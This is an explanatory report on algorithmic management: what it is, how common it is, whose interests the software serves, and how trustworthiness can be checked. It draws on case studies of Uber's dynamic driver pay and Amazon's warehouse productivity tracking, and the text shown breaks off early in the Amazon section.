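# Algorithmic management: whose interests AI managers serve and how their trustworthiness is verified

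## What algorithmic management is and whose agent the software is

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's job, which includes assigning work to people and directing, monitoring, evaluating, paying and disciplining them. People first used the term for digital labour platforms, the companies that match drivers, couriers or freelancers with customers through an app, but it now covers conventional workplaces too. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a report from the European Union's agency for living and working conditions, reports that the practice is most common in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport and storage. An AI manager is any system that makes or recommends management decisions, from a scoring rule in a spreadsheet to an agent built on a large language model. The main questions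 about such a system are whose objectives it pursues and how anyone could find out.

Researchers disagree about what counts as algorithmic management. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, includes collecting data about workers, even if nobody processes the data. Under the definition in its *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, an electronic time clock would count. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) treats monitoring separately and limits the term to software that controls, coordinates or manages work. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, so a law that regulates only AI covers only some of these tools.

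### What the software does and how it decides

The most familiar function is assigning work, as when a program at a repair firm sends a particular technician to the next call-out. Software can also direct how the work is done. For example, a handheld screen shows a warehouse picker the next shelf and the order of the steps. Monitoring can cover much more than hours and speed, and the OECD's list of uses includes tracking a worker's location, alertness, and the content or tone of calls and emails. Software evaluates workers when it ranks call-centre staff by the number of calls they close. It also sets pay, for example when the ride-hailing company Uber calculates what a driver will earn for a trip. Discipline ranges from an automatic warning for lateness to deactivation, which means closing or suspending a platform worker's account.

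These functions use one another's outputs. Suppose a scanner logs every gap between scans as idle time, including the minutes a worker spends clearing a blocked aisle. The log lowers the worker's ranking, the ranking triggers a warning, and the worker sees only the warning. To contest it, someone has to trace it back to the definition of idle time, which a person chose long before, perhaps at another company.

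How easily anyone can trace a decision depends on the kind of system. A fixed rule, such as a warning after three late arrivals in a month, is the simplest because anyone who can read it knows what it will do. An optimiser searches many possible schedules or routes for the one that scores best on a stated objective, such as the lowest wage bill, within stated constraints, such as a minimum rest between shifts. Its designers write the objective, but no person chooses the resulting schedule or route, and anything missing from both the objective and the constraints has no effect on the result.

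The objective is harder to see in a learned score. Engineers fit a model to past records so that it predicts some quantity, such as the chance that a worker will quit within six months, and their most important choice is which quantity to predict. A model that learns to predict supervisors' past ratings will reproduce those supervisors' judgement, including their prejudices. A language-model agent receives its goals in ordinary sentences and acts through tools such as email, calendars and payment accounts. Since 2026 one such agent has run a real shop with human staff. Such an agent's conduct depends on the owner's instructions, the developer's training and whatever people write to it during the day. An investigator therefore learns less from reading its instructions than from reading a rule, and has to rely more on records of what the agent did. Many workplaces could combine several of these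 systems, for example by feeding a learned forecast of demand into an optimiser that sets shifts and using a fixed rule to penalise workers who miss them.

### How common it is

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is range from a tenth of workers to nine-tenths of firms, mostly because researchers count different things. The OECD asked over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States which of fifteen tools their firms provide for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. If firms with at least one tool are counted as adopters, 90 per cent of firms in the United States use algorithmic management, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), the working paper that reports these figures, describes a survey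 of firms, but the answers come from individual managers, who may not know every program their employer uses.

The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition, and the breakdown by function is more informative. In the European countries, 69 per cent of firms have tools that instruct workers and 67 per cent have tools that monitor them, but only 35 per cent have tools that evaluate them. The Japanese figures are 25, 32 and 11 per cent respectively. Around 90 per cent of American firms report having each type, and more than three-quarters of American managers say their firms provide ten or more of the fifteen tools. Across all six countries, software that sanctions poor performance (14 per cent) is rarer than software that rewards good performance (23 per cent).

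The European Commission published a second employer survey, a Flash Eurobarometer, on 14 October 2026. It covered small and medium-sized enterprises and "mid-caps", the companies just above them in size, but not the largest employers. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42 per cent of these companies already use "AI and AM" (algorithmic management) and another 21 per cent plan to. Because the 42 per cent combines the two, it includes firms that have a customer chatbot but no software that affects their staff. Customer service is the most common use, at 47 per cent, followed by monitoring performance and productivity at 36 per cent, and logistics, planning and staff scheduling at 30 per cent.

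News reports differ on the base for those percentages. EUbusiness gives 36 per cent as a share of "the interviewed enterprises", while The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* gives the same figures as shares of the companies that use the tools. The Brussels Times is probably right, because the reported 47 per cent using the tools for customer service cannot be a share of all companies if only 42 per cent use them at all. If so, about 15 per cent of the surveyed companies monitor performance with these tools (36 per cent of 42 per cent), and about 13 per cent use them for planning and scheduling.

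In the Eurobarometer, some 90 per cent of companies also say that people take the decisions, a reassuring figure that deserves some caution. EUbusiness adds that only 2 per cent of decisions are fully automatic, whereas the Romanian report *Eurobarometru*, from caleaeuropeana.ro, says that 2 per cent of companies use fully automated systems. Both figures rely on companies' descriptions of themselves. According to dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026), the survey's definition includes tools that only recommend, with or without AI. A manager who clicks through a recommendation without weighing it therefore still counts as a person deciding, but does not provide human review in any useful sense, meaning a person's examination of an automated decision with power to change it.

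Surveys of workers yield lower figures. Eurofound reports, from interviews in 2024, that a computer program monitors the performance of 19 per cent of employees in the European Union, allocates the tasks of 18 per cent and determines the working hours of 10 per cent. These figures may include partial automation, since a related chart from the same survey, Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026), includes workers if a program does the task to a large extent or to some extent. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues surveyed 70,316 people by telephone in late 2024 and early 2025 and found that 24 per cent of workers have their working time allocated automatically, more than double Eurofound's figure for hours. Differences in wording could explain part of the gap, and so could Eurofound's use of face-to-face interviews.

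Worker surveys miss software that workers don't know about. But they measure workers' exposure, which firm-level counts cannot, since the OECD's figures count a company as an adopter even if it uses only one tool in one department. Exposure is far heavier on platforms. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) cites a survey of people who do professional work remotely through online platforms, in which three-quarters of participants reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance.

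### Software between owner and worker

Economists describe delegation as a relation between a principal, whose objectives are supposed to count, and an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. Delegation is difficult because the agent has their own interests and knows things the principal cannot observe. A shop owner who hires a manager has this problem with the manager, and the manager has it with the staff.

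Replacing a manager with software changes the owner's side of the problem. A scheduling program has no salary to negotiate or career to protect, but it needs a specification, and the owner's real aims (a shop that customers like, staff who stay, a profit next year as well as this one) are hard to specify. Somebody has to replace them with a proxy measure, a quantity that the system can record and optimise. For example, calls closed per hour might stand in for helpful service.

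A vendor often makes the choices built into management software. A company that sells scheduling or monitoring software to many employers has to choose default settings, and a busy client may never change them. The vendor also has a reason to favour results that will show on a dashboard before the contract is up for renewal, even if other results matter more to the client. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, an opinion article, says that pay, targets and disciplinary rules, which are traditional subjects of collective bargaining, start to look like technical necessities and become harder to challenge once an employer buys software with those choices built in. The article argues that employers should remain responsible for the software they buy and that vendors should answer for its flaws. Unclear accountability for a wrong decision was the most common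 problem that managers who use these tools reported to the OECD, at 28 per cent.

The worker is an agent in this arrangement, not one of the system's principals. The software takes account of workers' interests in safe work, predictable hours and fair pay only if the owner, the vendor or the law has put them into the specification. Customers pay for the service and may supply the ratings the software uses to judge workers, but they rarely see what the system optimises or whether it serves them. In ordinary employment, then, the AI manager acts for the employer, though the specification may not fully capture the employer's aims, and the vendor or the model's developer may have added to it.

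Two bodies of theory explain why the translation goes wrong. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), considered a worker with limited attention and several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Rewarding the measured task raises effort on it and draws effort away from everything else. In their best-known example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have reason to drill pupils for the test at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking. If the neglected task matters enough, the employer does better with a fixed wage than with a bonus, even when the measured output is perfectly observable. Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, so that strong incentives for the first group do not draw effort away from the second.

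The analysis applies fairly strongly to monitoring software, because computers have cut the cost of measuring some parts of a job much more than others. Recording scans, keystrokes and minutes now costs almost nothing, while assessing a worker's patience with a confused customer costs about as much as it ever did. An employer who responds by rewarding whatever has become cheap to count will widen the imbalance that the theory describes.

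In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare the reward that designers give an AI system to an incomplete contract. A contract is incomplete when it does not provide for every circumstance, because the parties cannot foresee them all, cannot describe them or could not prove them in court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are incomplete for much the same reasons. People fill the gaps in a contract with law, custom and common sense, so a labourer told to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if nobody mentioned it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over if that is the quickest route.

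A human shift manager told to cut overtime understands that there are unstated exceptions, such as the nurse whose relief has not arrived. An optimiser has only its objective and constraints. A language model's training text contains a great deal about such exceptions, which probably brings it closer to the human manager in ordinary cases. Only testing can show whether a model acts on them when its instructions press it towards a target.

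### A worked example

Suppose a call-centre worker divides an eight-hour day between *m* hours on measured output, such as calls closed, and *c* hours on care that no system records, such as making sure the caller's problem will not come back. The value of the day's work is 12√m + 12√c, so each activity has diminishing returns. The first hour on either activity adds 12, while the fourth adds only about 3.2.

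| Hours on *m* | Hours on *c* | Value from *m* (12√m) | Value from *c* (12√c) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 48.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 29.4 | 17.0 | 46.4 |
| 7 | 1 | 31.7 | 12.0 | 43.7 |
| 8 | 0 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 33.9 |

An even split of four hours each is best, because moving a little time from one activity to the other then adds as much value to one as it takes from the other. Suppose the firm receives both kinds of value but its software rewards only *m*. A worker who responds only to the reward spends all eight hours on *m*. The recorded figure rises 41 per cent, from 24 to 33.9, while the total that the firm cares about falls 29 per cent, from 48 to 33.9. Someone who saw only the recorded figure would think the system was a success. In a measurement failure like this one, the system improves its proxy measure at the expense of what its own principal wants.

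Such failures may go unnoticed for a while because the early losses are small. In the table, moving the first two hours away from care reduces total value to the firm by only 1.6, while moving the last hour reduces it by 9.8. Mild pressure on a proxy may therefore do little damage, and a pilot that applies it may look harmless. The firm has reason to fix a measurement failure once it finds one, because the firm bears the loss. If it can measure care, for instance by checking how many callers ring again about the same problem, it can reward both activities and restore the even split. Otherwise, Holmström and Milgrom's fixed wage may do better, provided the worker is conscientious enough to divide the day sensibly without a bonus.

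Suppose instead that *c* is time that benefits only the worker, such as pauses, stretching, or a change of task before the wrists begin to hurt. The firm now receives 12√m and the worker receives 12√c. Compared with the even split, when *m* is eight hours the firm gains 9.9 and the worker loses 24. The hours and the total are the same as before, but the firm has no mistake to correct, because it prefers *m* = 8. Better measurement would not help the worker, because a sensor that recorded every pause accurately would only make pauses easier to find and eliminate. This is a conflict of interest, in which the system serves its principal well but harms workers or, in other cases, customers.

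Since the worker loses more than the firm gains, the two could in principle strike a bargain. The worker would give up as much as 24 to keep the four hours, and the firm would need only 9.9 to agree. A worker who understood the regime in advance and had another job to go to would demand a higher wage to accept it, and the firm would find that eight hours of *m* was not worth the extra pay. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether workers know what the software does, can leave, and have a union or a statute that gives them bargaining power.

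Measurement failures and conflicts of interest are seldom easy to separate in practice. Pauses that prevent injuries also save the firm sick pay and recruitment costs months later, so a firm whose software measures only this week's output may be harming itself as well as its staff. One practical test is whether the owner would change the software's settings after seeing the full consequences. If so, the problem is a measurement failure; otherwise it is a conflict of interest, which a more accurate system will not solve.

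In surveys, the harm to workers varies with what the software does. Eurofound finds that employees under algorithmic management generally report more job strain, a state in which the demands of a job exceed the resources for meeting them. Among people whose jobs are already strained, performance monitoring is associated with greater exhaustion and more conflict between work and family. Automated task allocation shows no such association, and automated scheduling may slightly ease the burden. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues find more stress and less autonomy where employers combine physical monitoring with automated direction, as in transport and logistics, but no significant harm where offices combine activity monitoring with automated evaluation. These are associations from a single point in time, and employers may monitor hard jobs more. The strain figures also don't show whether the employer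 was losing as well.

Some of the apparent conflict may come from poor design. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez ran a laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms, using a simulated system whose features affected both productivity and job quality. According to Social Europe's article, consultation among workers, managers and works councils (elected bodies that represent employees) could lead to designs "judged to preserve productivity gains while improving job quality". In terms of the worked example, those firms could still make one side better off without making the other worse off. However, output on a working production line might respond differently from output in the simulation.

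### Three things "trustworthy" can mean

A vendor, an employer and a regulator may each mean something different when they call an AI manager trustworthy. An owner usually means that the system does what the owner wants. To establish this, someone has to compare the system's results with everything the owner values, including what the dashboard doesn't show. In the worked example, the claim is false if care benefits the firm and true if it benefits only the worker, even though the software and the worker's day are the same in both cases.

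When workers and labour inspectors call a system trustworthy, they are more likely to mean that it treats people lawfully and fairly. Serving the owner's interests is not evidence of that, and may be evidence against it where those interests conflict with workers' interests. Lawful treatment can also be unfair. According to the Social Europe article, a system can satisfy data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets.

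The remaining claim is that outsiders can check whether a system is loyal and fair. A system might be both without anyone outside the company being able to tell. To check, outsiders need access to the system's objective, its records and what happened to the people concerned. Even within companies, 27 per cent of the managers who use such tools told the OECD that they or their colleagues could not follow the logic of a decision or recommendation. Nearly 90 per cent of managers say their firms have at least one measure to govern the tools, most often written guidelines, which record what the company intends. An audit, in which someone other than those who run the system examines it against a stated criterion, can go further, but it is limited by that criterion and by the data the auditor can access. According to the OECD, researchers have yet to measure how well any of these measures work.

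## How Uber's algorithm sets drivers' pay

Uber's software chooses which driver to offer each ride to, what the passenger pays and what the driver earns. The company's revenue comes from the difference between the fare and the driver's pay. Drivers could once work out that difference because Uber took a fixed percentage of every fare, but in many places they no longer can. Some of the best evidence on what has happened to their pay comes from records that 258 British drivers obtained from Uber under data protection law.

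### How a ride reaches a driver

When a passenger enters a destination, the app shows a total fare. According to Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026), the fare reflects estimated time and distance, expected traffic and demand, plus tolls, taxes and fees. If requests in a small area outnumber available drivers, surge pricing raises fares there until the two balance.

The software then selects a driver based on who is online nearby, the type of vehicle the passenger wants and special cases such as airport queues. Location, measured in travel time, gets the most weight. The nearest driver does not always get the offer, because the software is designed to make as many trips as possible happen across the whole area with little waiting. It also uses a driver's "likelihood to accept a trip based on their past behavior or preferences", according to Uber's privacy notice, as quoted in Human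 Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025).

The driver sees what the trip will pay and, in most markets, where it starts and ends. The driver can then accept the offer, decline it or let it expire. Pay depends partly on how far away the driver is, according to Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026). The passenger's price does not change after the request. Suppose the fare is 20, and Uber would pay 13 to a driver around the corner and 17 to one ten minutes away. Uber would keep 7 with the first driver and 3 with the second, using no information about either driver except their location.

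Prices that respond to demand can help drivers. Uber cites a 2024 paper by Juan Camilo Castillo, Glen Weyl and Uber scientist Dan Knoepfle about what happens when drivers are scarce and each request goes to the nearest free one. Some drivers then travel a long way to each pickup, so they carry fewer passengers and earn less. Some of them log off, which makes the shortage worse. Surge pricing and better matching can stop this cycle. This supports varying prices with demand, but it does not explain why drivers should be unable to see what passengers paid.

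### From a formula to two separate prices

In the United Kingdom, Uber used to calculate fares from distance and duration and keep a fixed percentage, at first 20 per cent and later 25, so drivers automatically earned more when passengers paid more. Binns, Stein and colleagues explain in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) that "dynamic pricing" ended that link. Uber introduced it in London in early 2023 and, according to drivers, across the country by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently. Both depend on the pickup and drop-off points, the time, the probability of a cancellation, and other factors that Uber has not disclosed.

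Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly statements and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. Around the end of 2024, it began showing each driver a weekly average take rate (the share of the customer's payment that a platform keeps), but not the rate for each trip.

Uber made similar changes elsewhere. It introduced "Upfront Fares" for American drivers in February 2022 and declined to give Human Rights Watch the full list of factors behind them. In Ontario, it replaced time-and-distance pay on 8 October 2024, according to the Rideshare Drivers Association of Ontario (2024). Drivers can now see what a trip will pay before they accept it, but they no longer have a rule they can use to check their pay or plan a week's work.

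### What British drivers' records show

Binns and his colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation that represents gig workers. Drivers authorised it to make legal demands for the data Uber held about them, and Uber typically replied with 40 to 45 files per driver. Because the files contained no identifier linking payments to trips, the researchers matched the two by timestamp. The resulting dataset covers 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers also held a workshop with 15 drivers to decide what to measure.

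The drivers' hourly pay depends on whether the time they spend waiting for trips counts as work. Uber counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted the time a driver is logged in and available for work, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. Between 2020 and 2024, the drivers averaged £29.46 an hour on Uber's definition and £15.98 on the tribunal's, before fuel, insurance and maintenance.

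Binns and colleagues then compared the years before and after dynamic pricing, adjusting for inflation. Average pay fell by 3 per cent on Uber's definition, from £37.01 to £35.91 an hour, and by 14 per cent on the tribunal's, from £22.20 to £19.06. Both measures use the same earnings, so the figures imply that drivers spent roughly 60 per cent of their logged-in time on paid work before the change and 53 per cent after it. Most of the fall on the tribunal's measure therefore came from longer waits rather than lower pay for time on the job.

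In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Drivers at the workshop blamed the recruitment of more drivers, and one said it costs Uber nothing to have them all on the road at once. Extra drivers shorten passengers' waits, but the drivers bear the cost of the idle time. If recruitment is why waiting grew, the problem is a conflict of interest rather than a measurement failure.

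Uber disputes that waiting is work. In *When platform work starts*, the company links the court's finding to penalties for declining trips and says it has imposed none since 2017. Its contracts also let drivers use rival apps while they wait. Uber's files don't include income from those apps, so the Oxford data could understate some drivers' total hourly earnings.

### Why an average take rate can mislead

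When the BBC reported take rates as high as 47 per cent, an Uber spokesman replied that these did not hold when averaged over a week, and that the take rate had been stable for years. The Oxford data support him on one measure, since Uber's mean take rate across trips was still 25 per cent after dynamic pricing. However, the median was 29 per cent, and Uber kept more than half of some fares. On other trips it lost money by paying the driver more than the passenger had paid.

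Uber's average take rate per trip can stay the same while its share of total fares rises. Suppose a driver earns 15 on each of three trips, for which passengers pay 20, 30 and a discounted 15. Uber's take rates are 25, 50 and 0 per cent, which average 25 per cent, but it keeps 20 of the 65 that passengers paid, or about 31 per cent.

| Passenger's fare | Driver's pay | Uber keeps | Take rate | Driver's pay at a fixed 25% commission |
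|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 0% | 11.25 |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 25% | 15.00 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 50% | 22.50 |
| **Total: 65** | **45** | **20** | **31% of all fares** | **48.75** |

The mean of the three take rates is 25 per cent, the same as the old commission. Yet Uber keeps 20 of the 65 that passengers paid, 23 per cent more than the 16.25 it would keep under a fixed commission. The simple average does not reflect this because it weights all trips equally, while Uber takes its largest share from the largest fare. The driver sees 15 each time and so has no way to notice the difference.

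In the British data, too, the more passengers paid per minute, the larger Uber's share tended to be and the less the driver earned per minute. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept after paying the driver, but before its other costs, rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 per hour of trip time between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024.

Uber's files lacked usable fares for the year before dynamic pricing, so that estimate leaves out the months in which Uber changed its payment system to comply in part with the Supreme Court ruling. Prices in general also rose quickly between the two periods, so inflation accounts for part of the increase unless the figures are adjusted for it. The pattern also does not prove that Uber targets expensive trips. If fares and pay vary independently, the trips with the highest take rates will tend to be those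 with high fares and low pay, even without any targeting.

The take rate also depends on how it is defined. Uber says that it keeps about 20 per cent in the United States, but only after deducting insurance, which state laws require. By its own account, insurance made up 31 per cent of the average fare in California in December 2025 and 15 per cent in Texas. A Californian driver who compares their pay with the passenger's fare will therefore find a gap much larger than 20 per cent.

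### Who lost, and whether pay became unpredictable

Averages also hide differences between drivers. For 114 drivers with records in every month from a year before the change to a year after, average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues describe the average fall as larger than in the full sample, but their published figures show a smaller one, perhaps because only the full-sample figures are adjusted for inflation. The drivers who gained and those who lost had earned similar amounts before the change. Their pay then diverged, but had begun to converge again by late 2024. Neither hours worked nor years of experience clearly explained who gained.

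To test how predictable drivers' pay was, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in later years from more than 60 variables, including distance, duration and time of day. They scored the models with R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on trips in 2023, the year dynamic pricing began. The researchers conclude that drivers' past experience of which trips pay well may no longer help them.

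The full results are less clear. The researchers say that data from before 2022 consistently predict pay in 2023 and 2024 poorly, yet in their own table a model trained on 2019 data scores 0.83 for 2024, and one trained on 2017 data scores 0.79 for 2023. A score of −54 suggests that something in the 2022 data badly distorted the model's predictions, and a change in how Uber recorded payments is as plausible a cause as a change in how it set them. Models trained and tested within 2023 or 2024 also did well, so pay under the new system still follows patterns, but one driver has far less data to learn them from than 258 drivers have together.

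The study's main limitation is its sample of 258 volunteers, out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in the country. People who sign up with an advocacy group may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The researchers also say they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. They attribute the new variation in take rates directly to dynamic pricing, but can say only that lower pay and longer waits coincided with it.

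### Evidence from American workers

The United States has no comprehensive federal data protection law that would let drivers make similar requests. For *The Gig Trap*, Human Rights Watch instead interviewed 95 platform workers in 13 states between 2021 and 2023, and surveyed 127 in Texas. The workers drove, shopped or delivered for Uber and six other companies.

The median respondent in Texas earned $5.12 an hour, nearly 30 per cent below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. This figure includes tips and counts waiting time as work. To allow comparison with an employee's wage, it also deducts expenses and the benefits that an employer would normally pay on top of wages. It isn't an estimate for Uber drivers, and Human Rights Watch warns that the results do not generalise to other workers. Net pay was also low before Upfront Fares. Human Rights Watch cites an Economic Policy Institute estimate,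 based on Uber's data from 2015 to 2017, that drivers earned $9.21 an hour after similar deductions.

The interviews reveal more about how Uber influences drivers who can decline work. One driver in San Francisco could choose among bonuses of $150 for 50 trips in four days, $205 for 60 or $270 for 70. The smallest bonus worked out to $3 a trip, while raising the target from 60 to 70 added $6.50 for each extra trip. But if she chose the 70-trip target and stopped at 69, she would miss the bonus. A driver in Orange County, California, said such deadlines made him accept rides with pickups up to 20 minutes away.

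In the Texas survey, 40 of the 127 respondents said a platform had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those said the company later cleared them. Human Rights Watch recommends banning algorithms that set wages by dynamic pricing. In 2026 it published a second report on gig workers around the world. Uber did not respond to that report's allegations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *HRW report finds exploitative working conditions for gig workers*. Human Rights Watch also urged governments negotiating a treaty on platform work to guarantee fair pay, in *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026).

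### Algorithmic wage discrimination

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, the legal scholar Veena Dubal (2023) argues that such pay systems break with long-standing ideas of fair wages. She spent several years studying Californian drivers who were organising for better conditions. She defines algorithmic wage discrimination as paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas based on detailed data about location, behaviour, demand, supply or other factors. Her definition includes decisions about who gets which job, because these also determine hourly earnings.

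Dubal argues that American wage law rests on a minimum hourly rate and on equal pay for equal work. Algorithmic pay undermines both, since drivers cannot tell what they will earn in an hour, and two people doing the same job at the same time may earn different amounts. Companies also know enough to calculate the payment that will produce the behaviour they want, perhaps the lowest a particular driver will accept, while drivers can only guess at the formula. Many of the drivers who depended most on the work compared it to gambling. Dubal's *The House Always Wins* describes a driver who was one trip short of a $100 bonus for 96 rides, which Uber offered him in some weeks and not in others.

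Dubal doubts that transparency would solve the problem, because the formulas keep changing and workers who understood them would still have little power to refuse. She proposes a ban that workers could not waive. Deciding what to ban is difficult. Her definition appears to cover a surge payment offered to every driver near a stadium, because the payment makes hourly pay vary with location and demand. Drivers might well welcome that payment but object to one based on a guess about how badly they need money. Kala (2025) defines the practice more narrowly, as a company paying workers different hourly wages for the same task because an algorithm has inferred their personal preferences.

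### Whether Uber tailors pay to individuals

Uber's system meets Dubal's definition because pay for similar work varies with location, demand and other data. There is also good evidence, including the privacy notice, that Uber considers drivers' behaviour when it distributes trips. The San Francisco Public Press reports that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors in February 2024 that the company could improve its "targeting of different trips to different drivers based on their preferences" or on patterns in their behaviour.

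Choosing which driver to offer each trip can lower one driver's earnings even if every driver would be paid the same for the same trip. Suppose one driver accepts any trip that pays at least £1 a minute, and another declines anything below £1.30. If the software offers each trip to a driver likely to accept it, the less selective driver will get more of the £1 trips. That driver may earn less per hour on the road, even though the software never used their history to set a price.

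It is much less certain whether Uber also offers drivers different pay for the same trip because of their past behaviour. WFDD (2023) reported that two brothers opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, but with slightly better pay for one of them. They could only guess why. Uber says that prices update from second to second and that phones side by side can report different locations, so a system that did not personalise pay would also produce small differences.

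The Oxford study also leaves open whether Uber pays drivers the least they would accept. If it did, the drivers who accept trips most readily should tend to earn less, but drivers whose hourly pay held up or rose after the change had somewhat higher acceptance rates. However, accepting more trips also reduces waiting, which could hide lower pay per trip. Human Rights Watch's report *The Gig Trap* presents pay tailored to each worker's vulnerability as a risk that researchers and drivers have raised. *Why Gig Platform Wage Theft is a Governance Crisis* (Sathuluri, 2026) goes further than this evidence allows by treating such tailoring as an established finding of that report.

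Uber denies tailoring prices to individuals, but its most detailed denial concerns passengers. In response to a 2026 study of its prices by Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, Uber said that it does not personalise prices and that users' behaviour does not affect what riders pay. It attributed differences in drivers' pay to pickup distance, but did not say as specifically that drivers' behaviour has no effect on their pay. In a 2021 letter to Worker Info Exchange, Uber called suggestions that it varied prices based on user profiling "completely unfounded". Dubal quotes the letter and notes that outsiders cannot judge whether it is accurate.

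### What drivers value

An Uber spokesperson told the San Francisco Public Press that drivers "have full control" and that upfront prices let them decide which trips are worth their time. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey cited by Human Rights Watch, 49 per cent of current or recent platform workers said control over their schedule was a major reason for taking the work, and 35 per cent said the same of wanting to be their own boss. Lindsey Cameron of the Wharton business school, who studies ride-hail drivers, told Knowledge at Wharton that most people she talks to enjoy app-based work or think it is better than their alternatives. She calls it a "good bad job" because its attractions can hide problems in how the work is organised.

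This is a reason to be careful with reforms that would impose fixed shifts. It is little help in judging the pay formula, however, because Uber also offered flexible hours when it took a fixed commission. Drivers may prefer this job to their other options and still be worse off than they were in 2022. In the same Pew survey, more than half of platform workers said they had a poor understanding of how companies calculate their pay.

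### What drivers' data can establish

Data access requests let outsiders check a company's claims against its own records. With enough drivers, researchers can measure hourly pay, waiting time and Uber's share of each fare, using definitions the company would not choose. The Oxford team published its code and data, so others can test its conclusions. However, Uber decides how it records the data, and one change to its systems removed a year of usable fares. Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or involve lawyers before platforms answered at all, and Dutch courts have had to rule on drivers' rights to this data.

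More trip data would not necessarily reveal why a driver received a particular offer, because a driver's file doesn't include what Uber would have offered other drivers for the same trip or how much weight the software gave each factor. Controlled experiments by outsiders also have limits. Uber said that volunteer riders and drivers in the Consumer Reports study stood within a few feet of each other, which kept pickup payments unusually low and so raised the measured take rate. If that is right, the study overstated Uber's usual share. But putting drivers in one place also helps outsiders test whether Uber offers them different pay, because it rules out distance as an explanation.

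Uber could let an independent auditor test whether it tailors pay to individual drivers. The auditor could rerun the pricing software on a sample of real trips, replacing one driver's history with another's and changing nothing else. If the offered pay changed, Uber would be tailoring it to the individual. The auditor could do the same with the matching software to see how much a driver's past acceptances affect which trips they receive. The auditor could also examine the records of Uber's pricing experiments to learn whether the company judged them by drivers' hourly earnings or only by completed trips and revenue.

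## Targets and monitoring in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon employs more than 740,000 people in its American warehouses, and software times much of their work. It uses barcode scans to calculate each worker's speed and idle minutes, and the slowest workers can receive warnings and eventually lose their jobs. The fullest account is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), written by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee (HELP) under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The report is openly hostile to Amazon, and many of its claims rely on interviews with 135 workers who volunteered. But it also describes internal Amazon studies of whether the pace of work injures people, which are better evidence of what the company knew.

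### From scans to a score

A shift starts when a worker scans the barcode on their badge at a workstation. Items, shelves and containers have barcodes too. A stower, who puts goods into storage, scans each item and then the container it is going into. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) explains that these scans let the system calculate how fast each person is working.

The rate is the number of units a worker processes per hour. Workers told the Senate HELP Committee of expected rates as high as 350 for stowing, 450 for picking (taking ordered items out of storage) and 600 for sealing small packages, which allows six seconds per package. Takt time is the number of seconds between scans. One worker had to keep his average takt time to 13 seconds or less, including any time he spent stretching, using the toilet or dealing with a faulty machine. If he was away for five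 minutes, he would have to average just under 12 seconds for the other 55 minutes of that hour to meet the target.

Amazon also measures inactivity. It told the Committee that it records "unknown idle time" when a worker is logged in but inactive, or is logged out for a total of at least 30 minutes without a valid reason. Once this exceeds an hour in a shift, Amazon also logs "time off task". An earlier definition of time off task required only five unplanned minutes between scans.

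The scans leave out some work, such as restocking stations, clearing empty bins or training a colleague. One trainer told Cheon and Erickson that she has to enter a code by hand, or the computer shows her doing nothing. A gap in the data can therefore mean that someone stopped working or was doing work that isn't scanned.

### How Amazon sets the targets

Amazon denies having fixed quotas. In its published response to the Senate report, Amazon said that it bases expectations on what the team at each site achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season, and so asks only for what the vast majority of workers show they can do. Workers can still see numerical rates, however. Committee staff who toured a warehouse in Maryland saw a whiteboard listing the hourly work rates for specific jobs.

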